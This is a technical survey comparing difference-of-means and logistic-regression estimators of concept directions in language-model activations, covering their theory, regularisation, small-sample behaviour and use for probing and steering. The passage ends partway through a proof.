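# Difference of Means and Logistic Regression as Estimators of Concept Directions

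## The two estimators and the questions that divide them

Difference of means and logistic regression are two ways of estimating a concept direction, which is a vector in a language model's internal state along which the model appears to represent a concept such as truth, sentiment or refusal. Both methods use texts labeled by whether they show the concept, along with the numbers the model computes while processing those texts. Difference of means subtracts the average of these numbers for one group of texts from the average for the other. Logistic regression fits a classifier to separate the two groups and uses its weights as the vector. Researchers use the resulting vectors to detect a concept inside a model and to change what the model does, but the two methods can produce vectors that point in different directions.

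### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as taking the current vector, computing something from it and adding the result back. This running total is the residual stream, and the model converts its final value into a probability for every possible next token. An activation h is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) writes h as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. In the models that paper studies, h has several thousand entries.

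A single entry of h seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, but a weighted sum of the entries sometimes does. The list of weights is called a direction, and the weighted sum is the projection of h on that direction. If the model represents truth linearly, there is a direction on which true statements have high projections and false statements have low ones.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", which is true, and "The city of Baghdad is in China", which is false. A companion dataset holds the negations, "The city of X is not in Y". To find out which activations matter, they gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They stored the activations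 from the Toronto prompt, swapped them one at a time into runs on the Chicago prompt, and measured how the log probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. Swaps mattered over the city name, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and near the end of the prompt. At the last word and full stop, the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet produced a verdict. For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose to look for truth in the activation over the full stop at layer 15.

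The context of a statement is everything about it apart from the concept, including its topic, wording and sentence form. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities is of limited interest if it fails when the word "not" appears, because it may be tracking something other than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this failure in classifiers for simple affirmative facts. They were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified the negated versions the wrong way round. The problem went away in the middle layers.

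*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers a geometric explanation based on a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in it points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Another points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones, so affirmative statements alone do not distinguish the two. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extracts several directions. Some separate true from false in all the domains it tests, while others, found after removing the general ones, work mainly within a single domain. A context-general direction, one that stays valid when topic, wording or sentence form changes, can therefore exist alongside narrower ones. Which one a researcher finds depends on the data and the estimator.

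### The two recipes

For the difference of means, a researcher runs the model once on each city statement, stores h at the full stop, and computes

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average of h over the true statements and μ₋ the average over the false ones. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses this formula, under the name DiffMean, with only 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes whatever the two groups share on average. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, so anything that the name "Baghdad" adds equally to both activations cancels. They also drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true.

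Some behaviours, such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, have no natural opposite to pair with. For backtracking, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the positive examples. If a share π of the dataset is positive and both means are taken over the same kind of token position, the result is (1 − π)δ, which has the same direction as δ but is shorter.

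Logistic regression turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

It then looks for the weights w and the bias b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the n training examples, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum is the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy. A true statement with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to it, and one with p = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The direction is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between statements classified as true and those classified as false.

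The bias b shifts that boundary without rotating it and is not part of the direction. But leaving it out can distort w, because the boundary must then pass through the origin. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by subtracting the overall mean from every activation before fitting a classifier without a bias. The difference of means does not define a threshold; a common choice is the midpoint between the two class means.

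The last term of the formula is the regularisation, which penalises large weights with strength λ. With thousands of dimensions and a hundred examples, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any labelling of the data, even a random one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that measurements from such an overfitted classifier would be meaningless. Without a penalty, the loss also has no minimum when the separation is perfect, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further. Sadeghi and Becker note that, as the penalty vanishes, w tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. That direction depends on a few statements close to the boundary, whereas every statement counts equally towards its class mean.

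The term "the logistic-regression direction" is ambiguous unless someone states the penalty, or the number of training steps if there is no penalty. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) points out that the first step of gradient descent from zero gives a direction close to the difference of means. With equal numbers of true and false statements, that direction is exactly proportional to δ, because every p(h) equals one half at w = 0 and b = 0, and the negative gradient with respect to w is then δ/4. Later steps can move the direction away from δ, especially when there are few examples. Im and Li ran 1,000 steps.

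Both estimators need so little compute that it is not a serious reason to prefer one to the other. Each takes one forward pass of the model per example and no backward pass. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that a difference-of-means vector takes under five minutes to compute on a single GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples. A running sum is enough to compute δ. Logistic regression needs the stored activations, an optimiser and some way of choosing λ, but the optimisation is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

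*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the difference-of-means and logistic regression vectors at each layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, and 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes the difference in direction to overlap between the classes. Where positive and negative examples mix, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify more of them correctly. The paper treats this as a possible reason to prefer logistic regression in hard cases, but a rotation that improves classification may not make the vector better for other purposes.

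### Reading and steering

Reading means projecting an activation onto a direction and classifying by the result. Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are common measures of success. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold, so it depends on both the direction and the bias. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, and it needs no threshold. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the direction separates the classes well but points the wrong way, as happened with the early-layer classifiers on negated facts.

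Transfer is performance on a dataset that differs from the training data in topic, form or context. For example, a researcher might fit a direction on the city statements and test it on their negations. Even this simple test needs a baseline, because surface wording alone can produce a score worse than guessing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the wording of the city statements, without activations, and reached an accuracy of 0.35 on the negated ones.

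Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

h → h + αv

and observing the output. Here v is δ or w, and α sets the strength. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. The running cost is close to nil, and Li and colleagues show that one can even build their version permanently into the model by editing its bias terms.

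The length of the vector does not affect AUROC, but it matters greatly for steering. The difference of means has a natural length, because adding δ to the average false activation gives the average true one. The length of w depends on the penalty and the training time, so researchers have to rescale it by some convention. Im and Li, following Li and colleagues, use the standard deviation of the activations along w. Sadeghi and Becker rescale every direction to unit length and then set its strength relative to the length of h. Any claim that one direction steers better than another depends partly on these choices.

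Steering is one form of intervention, which means changing an activation during a run while leaving the input alone. The swap of Toronto for Chicago was another. Interventions can test whether a model uses a property to make its predictions, which reading the activations cannot do. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a classifier may show that a property correlates with a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. He cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which classifiers could recover a property from the model's representations even though it had the same value in every training example and so was useless for the model's task.

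### How the names arose

The classifier is the older tool. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks, named them probes, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Probes with logistic loss became a standard way to look for feature directions in language models.

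Li and colleagues compared the two estimators in June 2023. They worked on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than on the residual stream. They used logistic probes to find which heads separated true answers from false ones, and intervened on those heads. To choose the vector to add, they tested the "probe weight direction" against the vector from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones, which they called the "mass mean shift". They adopted the mass mean shift after it did better.

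Marks and Tegmark also used the shift as a classifier, which they called mass-mean probing. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they correct the shift by the within-class covariance, which gives the linear discriminant direction. Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) in December 2023. CAA averages the difference in residual-stream activations over many pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differ only in the final answer letter. The earlier Activation Addition method of Turner and colleagues used a single pair. Mass-mean, CAA vector, mean difference and DiffMean are all names for δ, up to its length.

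### Nuisance features and three questions

A nuisance feature is any feature other than the concept that varies in the data. It can cause trouble in two quite different ways.

Suppose that large and small cities occur equally often in true and false statements, and that the model represents city size along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark describe the general case. City size has the same average in both classes, so with enough examples it contributes nothing to δ. It still interferes with reading truth along δ, because statements about large cities will score as slightly more true, or slightly less true, than those about small ones. A classifier can reduce this interference by turning w away from the city-size direction, but w then no longer matches the truth direction. Such overlaps may well be typical, because a network that represents more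 features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular.

A nuisance feature can also correlate with the label. Close association between words, such as "Beijing" and "China", goes with truth in the affirmative statements and with falsehood in the negations. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement follows the same pattern. Marks and Tegmark found that its correlation with truth was 0.85 for the affirmative statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. The class means differ along such a feature, so δ contains it, and a classifier will tend to use it too. This mistake can't be detected from the affirmative statements alone, but when a probe is trained on statements and negations together, the two correlations work against each other.

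Whether a feature correlates with the label depends on the dataset. In the prompts of Panickssery and colleagues, activations always cluster by answer letter, "A" or "B". If each letter marks the desired behaviour equally often, the letter's effect averages out of δ, but if "A" always marks it, δ is partly a direction for the letter "A".

The choice between the estimators therefore depends on three questions. Which of them absorbs nuisance features, and what kind? Which gives a direction that transfers, so that a vector fitted on sentences like "The city of X is in Y" still separates true from false when the sentence contains "not" or is about Spanish vocabulary? Which estimator's vector changes the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" when a researcher adds it to the activations? The same estimator may not do best on all three.

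## What each estimator computes

The two directions have an exact relation in one idealised case. Suppose that the activations of true and false statements follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means θ and −θ, and that both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ. The difference of means is then δ = 2θ, whatever Σ is. Marks and Tegmark prove (Theorem F.1) that logistic regression gives a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹θ, and therefore to Σ⁻¹δ.

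### From Gaussian classes to Σ⁻¹δ

Bayes' rule gives the result in a few lines. If true and false statements are equally common, the log odds that a statement with activation h is true equal the log ratio of the two densities:

log [p(h | true) / p(h | false)] = −½(h − θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − θ) + ½(h + θ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h + θ) = 2θᵀΣ⁻¹h

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because both classes have the same Σ. This leaves a weighted sum of the entries of h, so the probability of truth is σ(w·h) with w = 2Σ⁻¹θ = Σ⁻¹δ. Logistic regression fits a function of this form. Its average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so with unlimited data and no penalty the fitted weights are Σ⁻¹δ. If true statements make up a share π of the data instead of half, the log odds gain a constant, log(π/(1 − π)), which changes the bias b but not w.

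Σ⁻¹δ is also the linear discriminant direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score has a higher AUROC in this Gaussian model.

A small example shows the effect of Σ⁻¹. Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently within each class, with variances 4 and 1, and let δ = (2, 2). Then Σ⁻¹δ = (0.5, 2). The difference of means weights both entries equally and lies at 45 degrees to the first axis. The logistic-regression direction lies at 76 degrees because it gives less weight to the noisier first entry. Projecting onto a unit vector along δ separates the average scores of the two classes by 2.8, compared with 2.4 along Σ⁻¹δ. But the standard deviation within each class is also larger, at 1.6 compared with 1.1. The AUROC is 0.90 for δ and 0.94 for Σ⁻¹δ.

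In general, the unit vector along δ maximizes the gap between the mean scores, while the one along Σ⁻¹δ maximizes that gap relative to the spread of the scores.

The derivation assumes that true and false statements have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the actual log odds are not a weighted sum of the entries. Logistic regression then finds the linear fit with the lowest loss, while the linear discriminant uses the average of the two covariances, so the two methods can give different directions. Logistic regression depends less on the Gaussian assumption because, as *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) explains, it needs an assumption about the form of the log odds, not a full model of the input distribution.

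### Whitening

Marks and Tegmark reach the formula another way, through whitening, a change of coordinates that gives each class variance 1 in every direction. The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2) does this by shrinking the axes along which the classes are wide and stretching those along which they are narrow. In the example, W halves the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, so both entries have variance 1 and the means differ by (1, 2).

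No direction is noisier than any other in round classes. The best boundary is therefore perpendicular to the line between the means, and both estimators give the same direction, Wδ. To score a new activation, a researcher whitens it and projects it on Wδ:

(Wδ)·(Wh) = (Σ⁻¹δ)·h

The right-hand side is a score on the original activation. Its weights are Σ⁻¹δ because W is applied twice, once to the means and once to h. In the example, halving the first entry of (1, 2) a second time gives (0.5, 2), as before.

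Wδ can also be read as the displacement from the false mean to the true mean in whitened space. The inverse of W maps this displacement back to δ in the original coordinates. The same whitened vector therefore corresponds to Σ⁻¹δ when treated as classifier weights and to δ when treated as a shift in the activations.

Marks and Tegmark estimate Σ by subtracting the class mean from each activation and taking the covariance of the residuals. Using the covariance around the overall mean instead would change the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction. This covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, which maps Σ⁻¹δ to a multiple of δ, so its inverse maps δ to a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ.

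### When the directions coincide

δ and Σ⁻¹δ have the same direction exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σδ = aδ for some number a. Then Σ⁻¹δ = δ/a. Geometrically, each class forms an ellipsoid, and one of its axes is parallel to the line between the means. With δ = (2, 0) in the example, the first entry would still be noisy, but it would be the only one that carried any information about the label and the classifier would have nothing to turn towards. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the classes are already round and every δ qualifies.

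The two estimators can disagree more when the variance within a class differs more across directions. Let K be the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these variances. The Kantorovich inequality implies that the cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is at least 2√K/(1 + K). This lower bound is 0.8 for K = 4 and about 0.2 for K = 100, where the directions can be up to 79 degrees apart. If the Gaussian model held for Qwen, a variance ratio of 4 would therefore be enough to allow the cosine of 0.80 between its two honesty vectors.

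### One path from classifier to difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker connect the two directions by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

When λ is much larger than every variance in Σ, Σ + λI is close to λI, its inverse is close to I/λ, and w_λ points nearly along δ. As λ approaches zero, w_λ approaches the linear discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, if Σ is invertible. In the two-entry example, the angle to the first axis is 76 degrees at λ = 0, 62 degrees at λ = 2.5 and 48 degrees at λ = 25, and it approaches 45 degrees as λ grows further.

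In the example, 2.5 is the average variance per entry. Sadeghi and Becker call this average τ and measure λ in multiples of it. They show that using w_λ is the same as using regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 1989. That method replaces Σ with a weighted average of Σ and τI, a round covariance with the same total variance. The two have equal weight when λ = τ.

The unit matters because models differ greatly in scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, τ is about 0.01 for the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for the Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would therefore put λ at about 100τ for Llama, well towards the difference-of-means end of the path, and at less than a thousandth of τ for Gemma, far towards the classifier end.

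### Penalties and early stopping

For Gaussian classes, penalised logistic regression lies on this same path. Write r for the strength of the classifier's penalty, to keep it apart from λ. Setting the gradient of the expected loss to zero, and using an identity for Gaussian averages known as Stein's lemma, gives

(cΣ + rI)w = qθ

Here q is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and c is the average of p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of truth. Both are scalars, so w is proportional to (Σ + (r/c)I)⁻¹δ, which is w_λ with λ = r/c. Since c is at most one quarter, λ is at least four times r. Leaving the penalty at a software default therefore selects a point on the path, and that point depends on the scale of the activations. Fixing the length of w also changes its direction, because the constraint enters the equation in the same place as r. Marks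 and Tegmark state their theorem for weights of length one, but its conclusion holds for the unconstrained minimum.

The strong-penalty limit does not require a Gaussian assumption. A large r keeps the weights near zero, where the logistic loss is approximately linear. The weights therefore point in the direction of steepest descent from zero, which is also the direction of the first gradient descent step from there. Im and Li show that this step points along δ when the classes are of equal size.

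If a share π of the statements is true and the classifier has no bias, the first step is instead proportional to

π(1 − π)δ + (π − ½)m

where m is the mean of all activations. The second term vanishes for balanced classes. It also vanishes if the researcher first subtracts m from every activation, as Marks and Tegmark do. Otherwise, an imbalance combined with a large mean activation can pull even the first step well away from δ.

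Later steps bring in the covariance. With balanced, centred data and small weights, each step of size η adds approximately

(η/4)(δ − Mw)

where M = Σ + θθᵀ is the covariance of all the data. The first step has w = 0 and is purely δ. Afterwards, the term Mw holds back growth along the directions in which the activations vary most. For the two-entry example with η = 0.4, this approximation gives a direction at 45 degrees after one step, 51 after two and 55 after three, on its way to 76. Stopping early thus has much the same effect as a penalty.

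### Fewer examples than dimensions

The results so far for where unpenalised logistic regression converges assume unlimited data. Gaussian classes overlap, so no flat boundary separates them perfectly, and the loss has a minimum at finite weights. With only a few hundred statements in a space of several thousand dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the classes perfectly, and the loss then has no minimum at finite weights.

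Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes instead. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, and for almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

This happens because examples with larger margins contribute less to each step. When the classifier gets an example right by a margin u = w·h (with the sign of h reversed for false statements), the example's contribution is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵘ. A statement with margin 5 then counts about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. If the weights double in length, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the statements closest to the boundary, known as support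 vectors, affect the direction.

Training approaches this limit very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w(t) and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period when the weights grow in length while their direction rotates slowly. A probe trained until the loss looked flat may still be well short of the limit, and two such probes can differ just because one was trained longer.

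The limit also depends on details of the fit. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, does not tend towards the maximum-margin direction. The common practice of including a bias by appending a constant 1 to every activation gives a slightly different separator, because the bias then counts towards the length being minimised. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with showing that the penalised solution also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, and add that a fixed penalty generally gives a different solution.

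Marks and Tegmark illustrate the weakness of logistic regression using separable data and the maximum-margin limit, while their Theorem F.1 assumes unlimited Gaussian data and gives Σ⁻¹θ. The maximum-margin solution and Σ⁻¹θ can both differ in direction from δ in a way that reduces interference from other features. However, they are generally different vectors, so a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

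The closed-form path has its own problem when examples are scarce, because the estimated Σ may have no inverse. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the deviations from the two class means span at most 98 dimensions. If activations have 4,000 entries, the estimated Σ has zero variance in at least 3,902 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker show that, up to overall length, w_λ keeps the component of δ in the zero-variance dimensions unchanged and multiplies the component along each remaining axis of Σ by λ/(e + λ), where e is the estimated variance along that axis. As λ shrinks to zero, so do these factors, leaving only the part of δ outside the span of the within-class deviations.

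This vector differs from the population's Fisher discriminant. It is perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample, so all true training statements get the same score, and all false ones share a different score. It separates the two classes perfectly in training, but it relies on dimensions in which the 100 statements happened not to vary, and a new statement will vary in some of them. The vector coincides with the maximum-margin direction (fitted with an unpenalised bias) only when every training statement is a support vector. Sadeghi and Becker therefore draw conclusions only about w_λ, not about trained probes.

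### Ignoring the covariance in high dimensions

Statisticians met the same problem with gene-expression data, which also have far more variables than observations. Classifiers that ignored correlations between variables often did better than those that estimated them. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved a version of this for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, comparing worst-case error rates over a range of class means and covariances.

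One of their two classifiers is Fisher's rule, which uses the estimated Σ⁻¹δ. When the estimated Σ has no inverse, they use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts it within the span of the observed deviations and discards everything outside that span. As the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, the worst-case error of this rule tends to one half, the error rate of random guessing. Their proof uses classes with equal variance in every direction, for which the span of the observed deviations is random. With 100 statements in 4,000 dimensions, that span captures on average about 2.5% of the squared length of δ.

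When λ is small, w_λ keeps the part of δ that the pseudo-inverse discards. For round classes, that part would be about 97.5% of δ's squared length, so w_λ would be almost parallel to δ. Bickel and Levina's proof is therefore a reason to be wary of inverting a badly estimated covariance, but it does not show that a regularised inverse fails in the same way.

Bickel and Levina's other classifier is the independence rule, also called naive Bayes, which sets all estimated correlations to zero and keeps only each variable's variance. Its worst-case error stays bounded as long as the number of examples grows faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. The bound depends on K₀, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If the best possible classifier has an error of 5%, the bound for the independence rule is 28% at K₀ = 30, though actual errors should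 typically be lower. Bickel and Levina estimate K₀ at roughly 30 for a leukaemia dataset on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's rule.

The guarantee can fail if many variables are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of 4,000 variables, K₀ is about 445 and the bound rises to 44%. The bound approaches 50% as the number of variables grows. Activations with a few strong directions of shared variation would be closer to this case than to the leukaemia data.

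The independence rule divides each entry of δ by that entry's variance, so it also differs from the difference of means. In the two-entry example, where the entries are uncorrelated, it would give Σ⁻¹δ. The plain difference of means ignores the variances as well as the correlations, so its loss depends on the variance ratio K of Σ itself. The example is the worst case for K = 4, and projecting on δ there keeps only 80% of the best possible gap relative to spread.

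The estimate of δ also contains error. Bickel and Levina assume that the class means have a structure that lets them shrink the noisy estimates. Fan and Fan, who studied problems such as tumour classification, showed that noise in the estimated class means can make even the independence rule as poor as random guessing when it uses every variable. They found the same for almost all linear discriminants.

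With 50 independent statements per class, the expected squared length of the error in the estimate of δ is the total within-class variance times (1/50 + 1/50), or 160τ in 4,000 dimensions. If the squared length of the true δ is below 160τ, more than half of the squared length of the estimate will typically be noise. The difference of means avoids the error that comes from estimating the covariance, but it can still be a poor estimate of the concept direction when the sample is small.

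### Small samples and large ones

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared how many examples generative and discriminative classifiers need. A generative classifier models the distribution of inputs within each class and then applies Bayes' rule to predict the label, while a discriminative classifier learns to predict the label directly from the input. They used naive Bayes and logistic regression as a matched pair because both give a linear boundary.

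With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier, which naive Bayes can at most match. With limited data, naive Bayes can have the lower error. In the worst case, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions d to approach its final error, while a number proportional to log d can be enough for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes estimates each mean and variance separately, and the chance that a given estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples are added, so a logarithmic increase in examples offsets the larger number of estimates that could go wrong. Going from 400 to 4,000 dimensions multiplies the number of examples needed by ten for logistic regression and by about 1.4 for naive Bayes.

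The logarithmic result holds only under certain conditions, such as when a fixed fraction of the variables carry information about the label and the variables are independent within each class. Ng and Jordan also formally analyse a classifier that minimises the number of training errors, which they treat as interchangeable with logistic regression, and they include no penalty on the weights. A strong penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, which gives it some of the same protection in small samples.

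Their experiments on 15 standard datasets supported the idea of two regimes, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression later catching up or overtaking it. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) repeated the comparison using the internal features of pretrained image models, which are closer to a language model's activations, to classify CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 photographs. Naive Bayes always converged much faster, but the crossover appeared mostly in models trained on labelled images. The sample size at which logistic regression becomes the better classifier, if there is one, therefore depends on the features themselves as well as on how many there are.

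## Theoretical arguments for intervening along the difference of means

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, Σ⁻¹δ is the best linear classifier. Marks and Tegmark nevertheless found that difference-of-means directions influenced a model's outputs more than logistic-regression directions did. Researchers have offered four arguments for preferring δ in interventions, drawn from neuroimaging, worst-case optimisation, concept erasure and least squares.

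### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists who trained classifiers on brain recordings ran into the problem a decade earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a minimal example with two sensors. The first records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude even though the second sensor records none of the signal.

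Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. A filter extracts a signal from the data, ŝ = w·x, and part of its job is to cancel noise. A pattern a describes the opposite relation, how strongly the signal appears at each sensor: x = aŝ + ε. In the two-sensor case the pattern is (1, 0). If the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, then the covariance of x with ŝ is a·Var(ŝ). It is also Σₕw, where Σₕ is the total covariance of the data, because ŝ = w·x. The pattern is therefore

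a = Σₕw / Var(ŝ)

The same formula applies to activations. As the previous section noted, the total covariance Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ maps the linear discriminant direction to a multiple of δ:

ΣₕΣ⁻¹δ = [1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern for the classifier Σ⁻¹δ points along δ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the best probe and the best steering direction might differ. The identity requires an invertible Σ but not Gaussian classes. The direction δ can also be found without a classifier, because the covariance of the activations with the label is π(1 − π)δ for any distribution with finite variances.

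In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so δ = (3, 0). Within each class, the two entries have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The linear discriminant direction is proportional to (1, 2), so the second entry gets twice as much weight as the first, even though its average is the same in both classes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls an entry like this a suppressor variable. Multiplying (1, 2) by the total covariance gives (2.67, 0), which is again along δ.

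Haufe and colleagues also simulated data from 64 sensors in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal, and compared each estimated vector with the true pattern. Over 100 datasets, the correlation was 0.44 for the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression, and 0.65 and 0.76 for two penalised versions. After conversion by the formula above, all three correlations were at least 0.96. The covariance of each sensor with the label matched the true pattern about as well. The unconverted weights were consistently large in one corner of the sensor grid where only the distractor was active.

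The argument for steering along δ assumes that truth enters the activations the way the signal enters the sensors. Under that assumption, adding δ (the pattern) reproduces the average change from a false statement to a true one. Adding the classifier's weight vector (the filter) also changes entries that are unrelated to truth and that the classifier uses only to cancel noise.

However, the pattern only describes how activations vary with the label, and contains no information about later layers. Haufe and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers control brain activity directly, for instance with light-sensitive neurons, and measure the effect on behaviour. They conclude that interpreting the weights in such an experiment requires a forward model of the behaviour. Steering is an experiment of this kind, since the researcher sets the activation and measures the output, so knowing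 how truth affects activations is not enough to predict how changing them will affect the answer.

### Measurement and intervention at the output

At the last layer of a language model, one can write down how activations affect the answer. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) do this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model multiplies the final vector λ for a context by a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the products determine the probabilities. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

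λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two word vectors provides weights for measuring gender, much like the weights of a probe. The intervention representation, by contrast, is the direction in which λ moves when the context changes from male to female and everything that can vary independently of gender, such as the language of the text, stays the same.

Suppose the word vectors are two-dimensional and differ by (1, 0) for gender and by (1, 1) for language. Adding the measurement weights (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds for both concepts by 1. Adding the intervention representation, (1, −1), raises the log odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for language unchanged. The intervention representation is longer, so it has less effect on gender per unit of length, but it does not also shift the output from English toward French.

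Park and colleagues connect the two representations through a "causal inner product", which defines angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In their concrete version, multiplying the measurement weights by the inverse covariance of the word vectors gives the intervention direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a change of coordinates. One matrix transforms the word vectors and its inverse transpose transforms the context vectors, which preserves the inner products between them. In the new coordinates, a single vector can represent the concept for both measurement and intervention. A large angle between a probe and a steering vector in the original coordinates is therefore weak evidence that they concern different concepts, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also notes.

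Park and colleagues agree with Haufe and colleagues that measuring and changing a concept can require different vectors, but not that the vector for changing it is δ. To get from measurement weights to a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the data, while Park and colleagues multiply by the inverse covariance of the word vectors, which the model uses to compute its output. The results match only if the two matrices happen to act on the measurement weights in the same way.

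Arguments about the output layer support only limited conclusions about steering, because researchers usually steer in the middle of a model and the layers between there and the output are not linear. The geometry is also in dispute. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

### The worst case when the readout is unknown

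If nobody knows how the later layers detect a concept, one can look for an edit that works however they do it. In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published Nora Belrose's proof that δ is the best choice for such an edit.

The argument allows for labels that are wrong or that miss the concept the model uses. For example, a dataset of true and false statements may contain common human misconceptions. Belrose supposes that some linear predictor η(h) = β·h + α captures the model's own version of the concept. She assumes only that η predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant, and calls such a predictor admissible. The edit adds a unit vector u to the activation, which changes η by u·β.

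Her first theorem is that β·δ > 0 for every admissible predictor, provided that the loss is convex and falls as scores move towards the correct label. Logistic loss meets both conditions. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose β·δ ≤ 0. The average score of true statements is then no higher than that of false ones.
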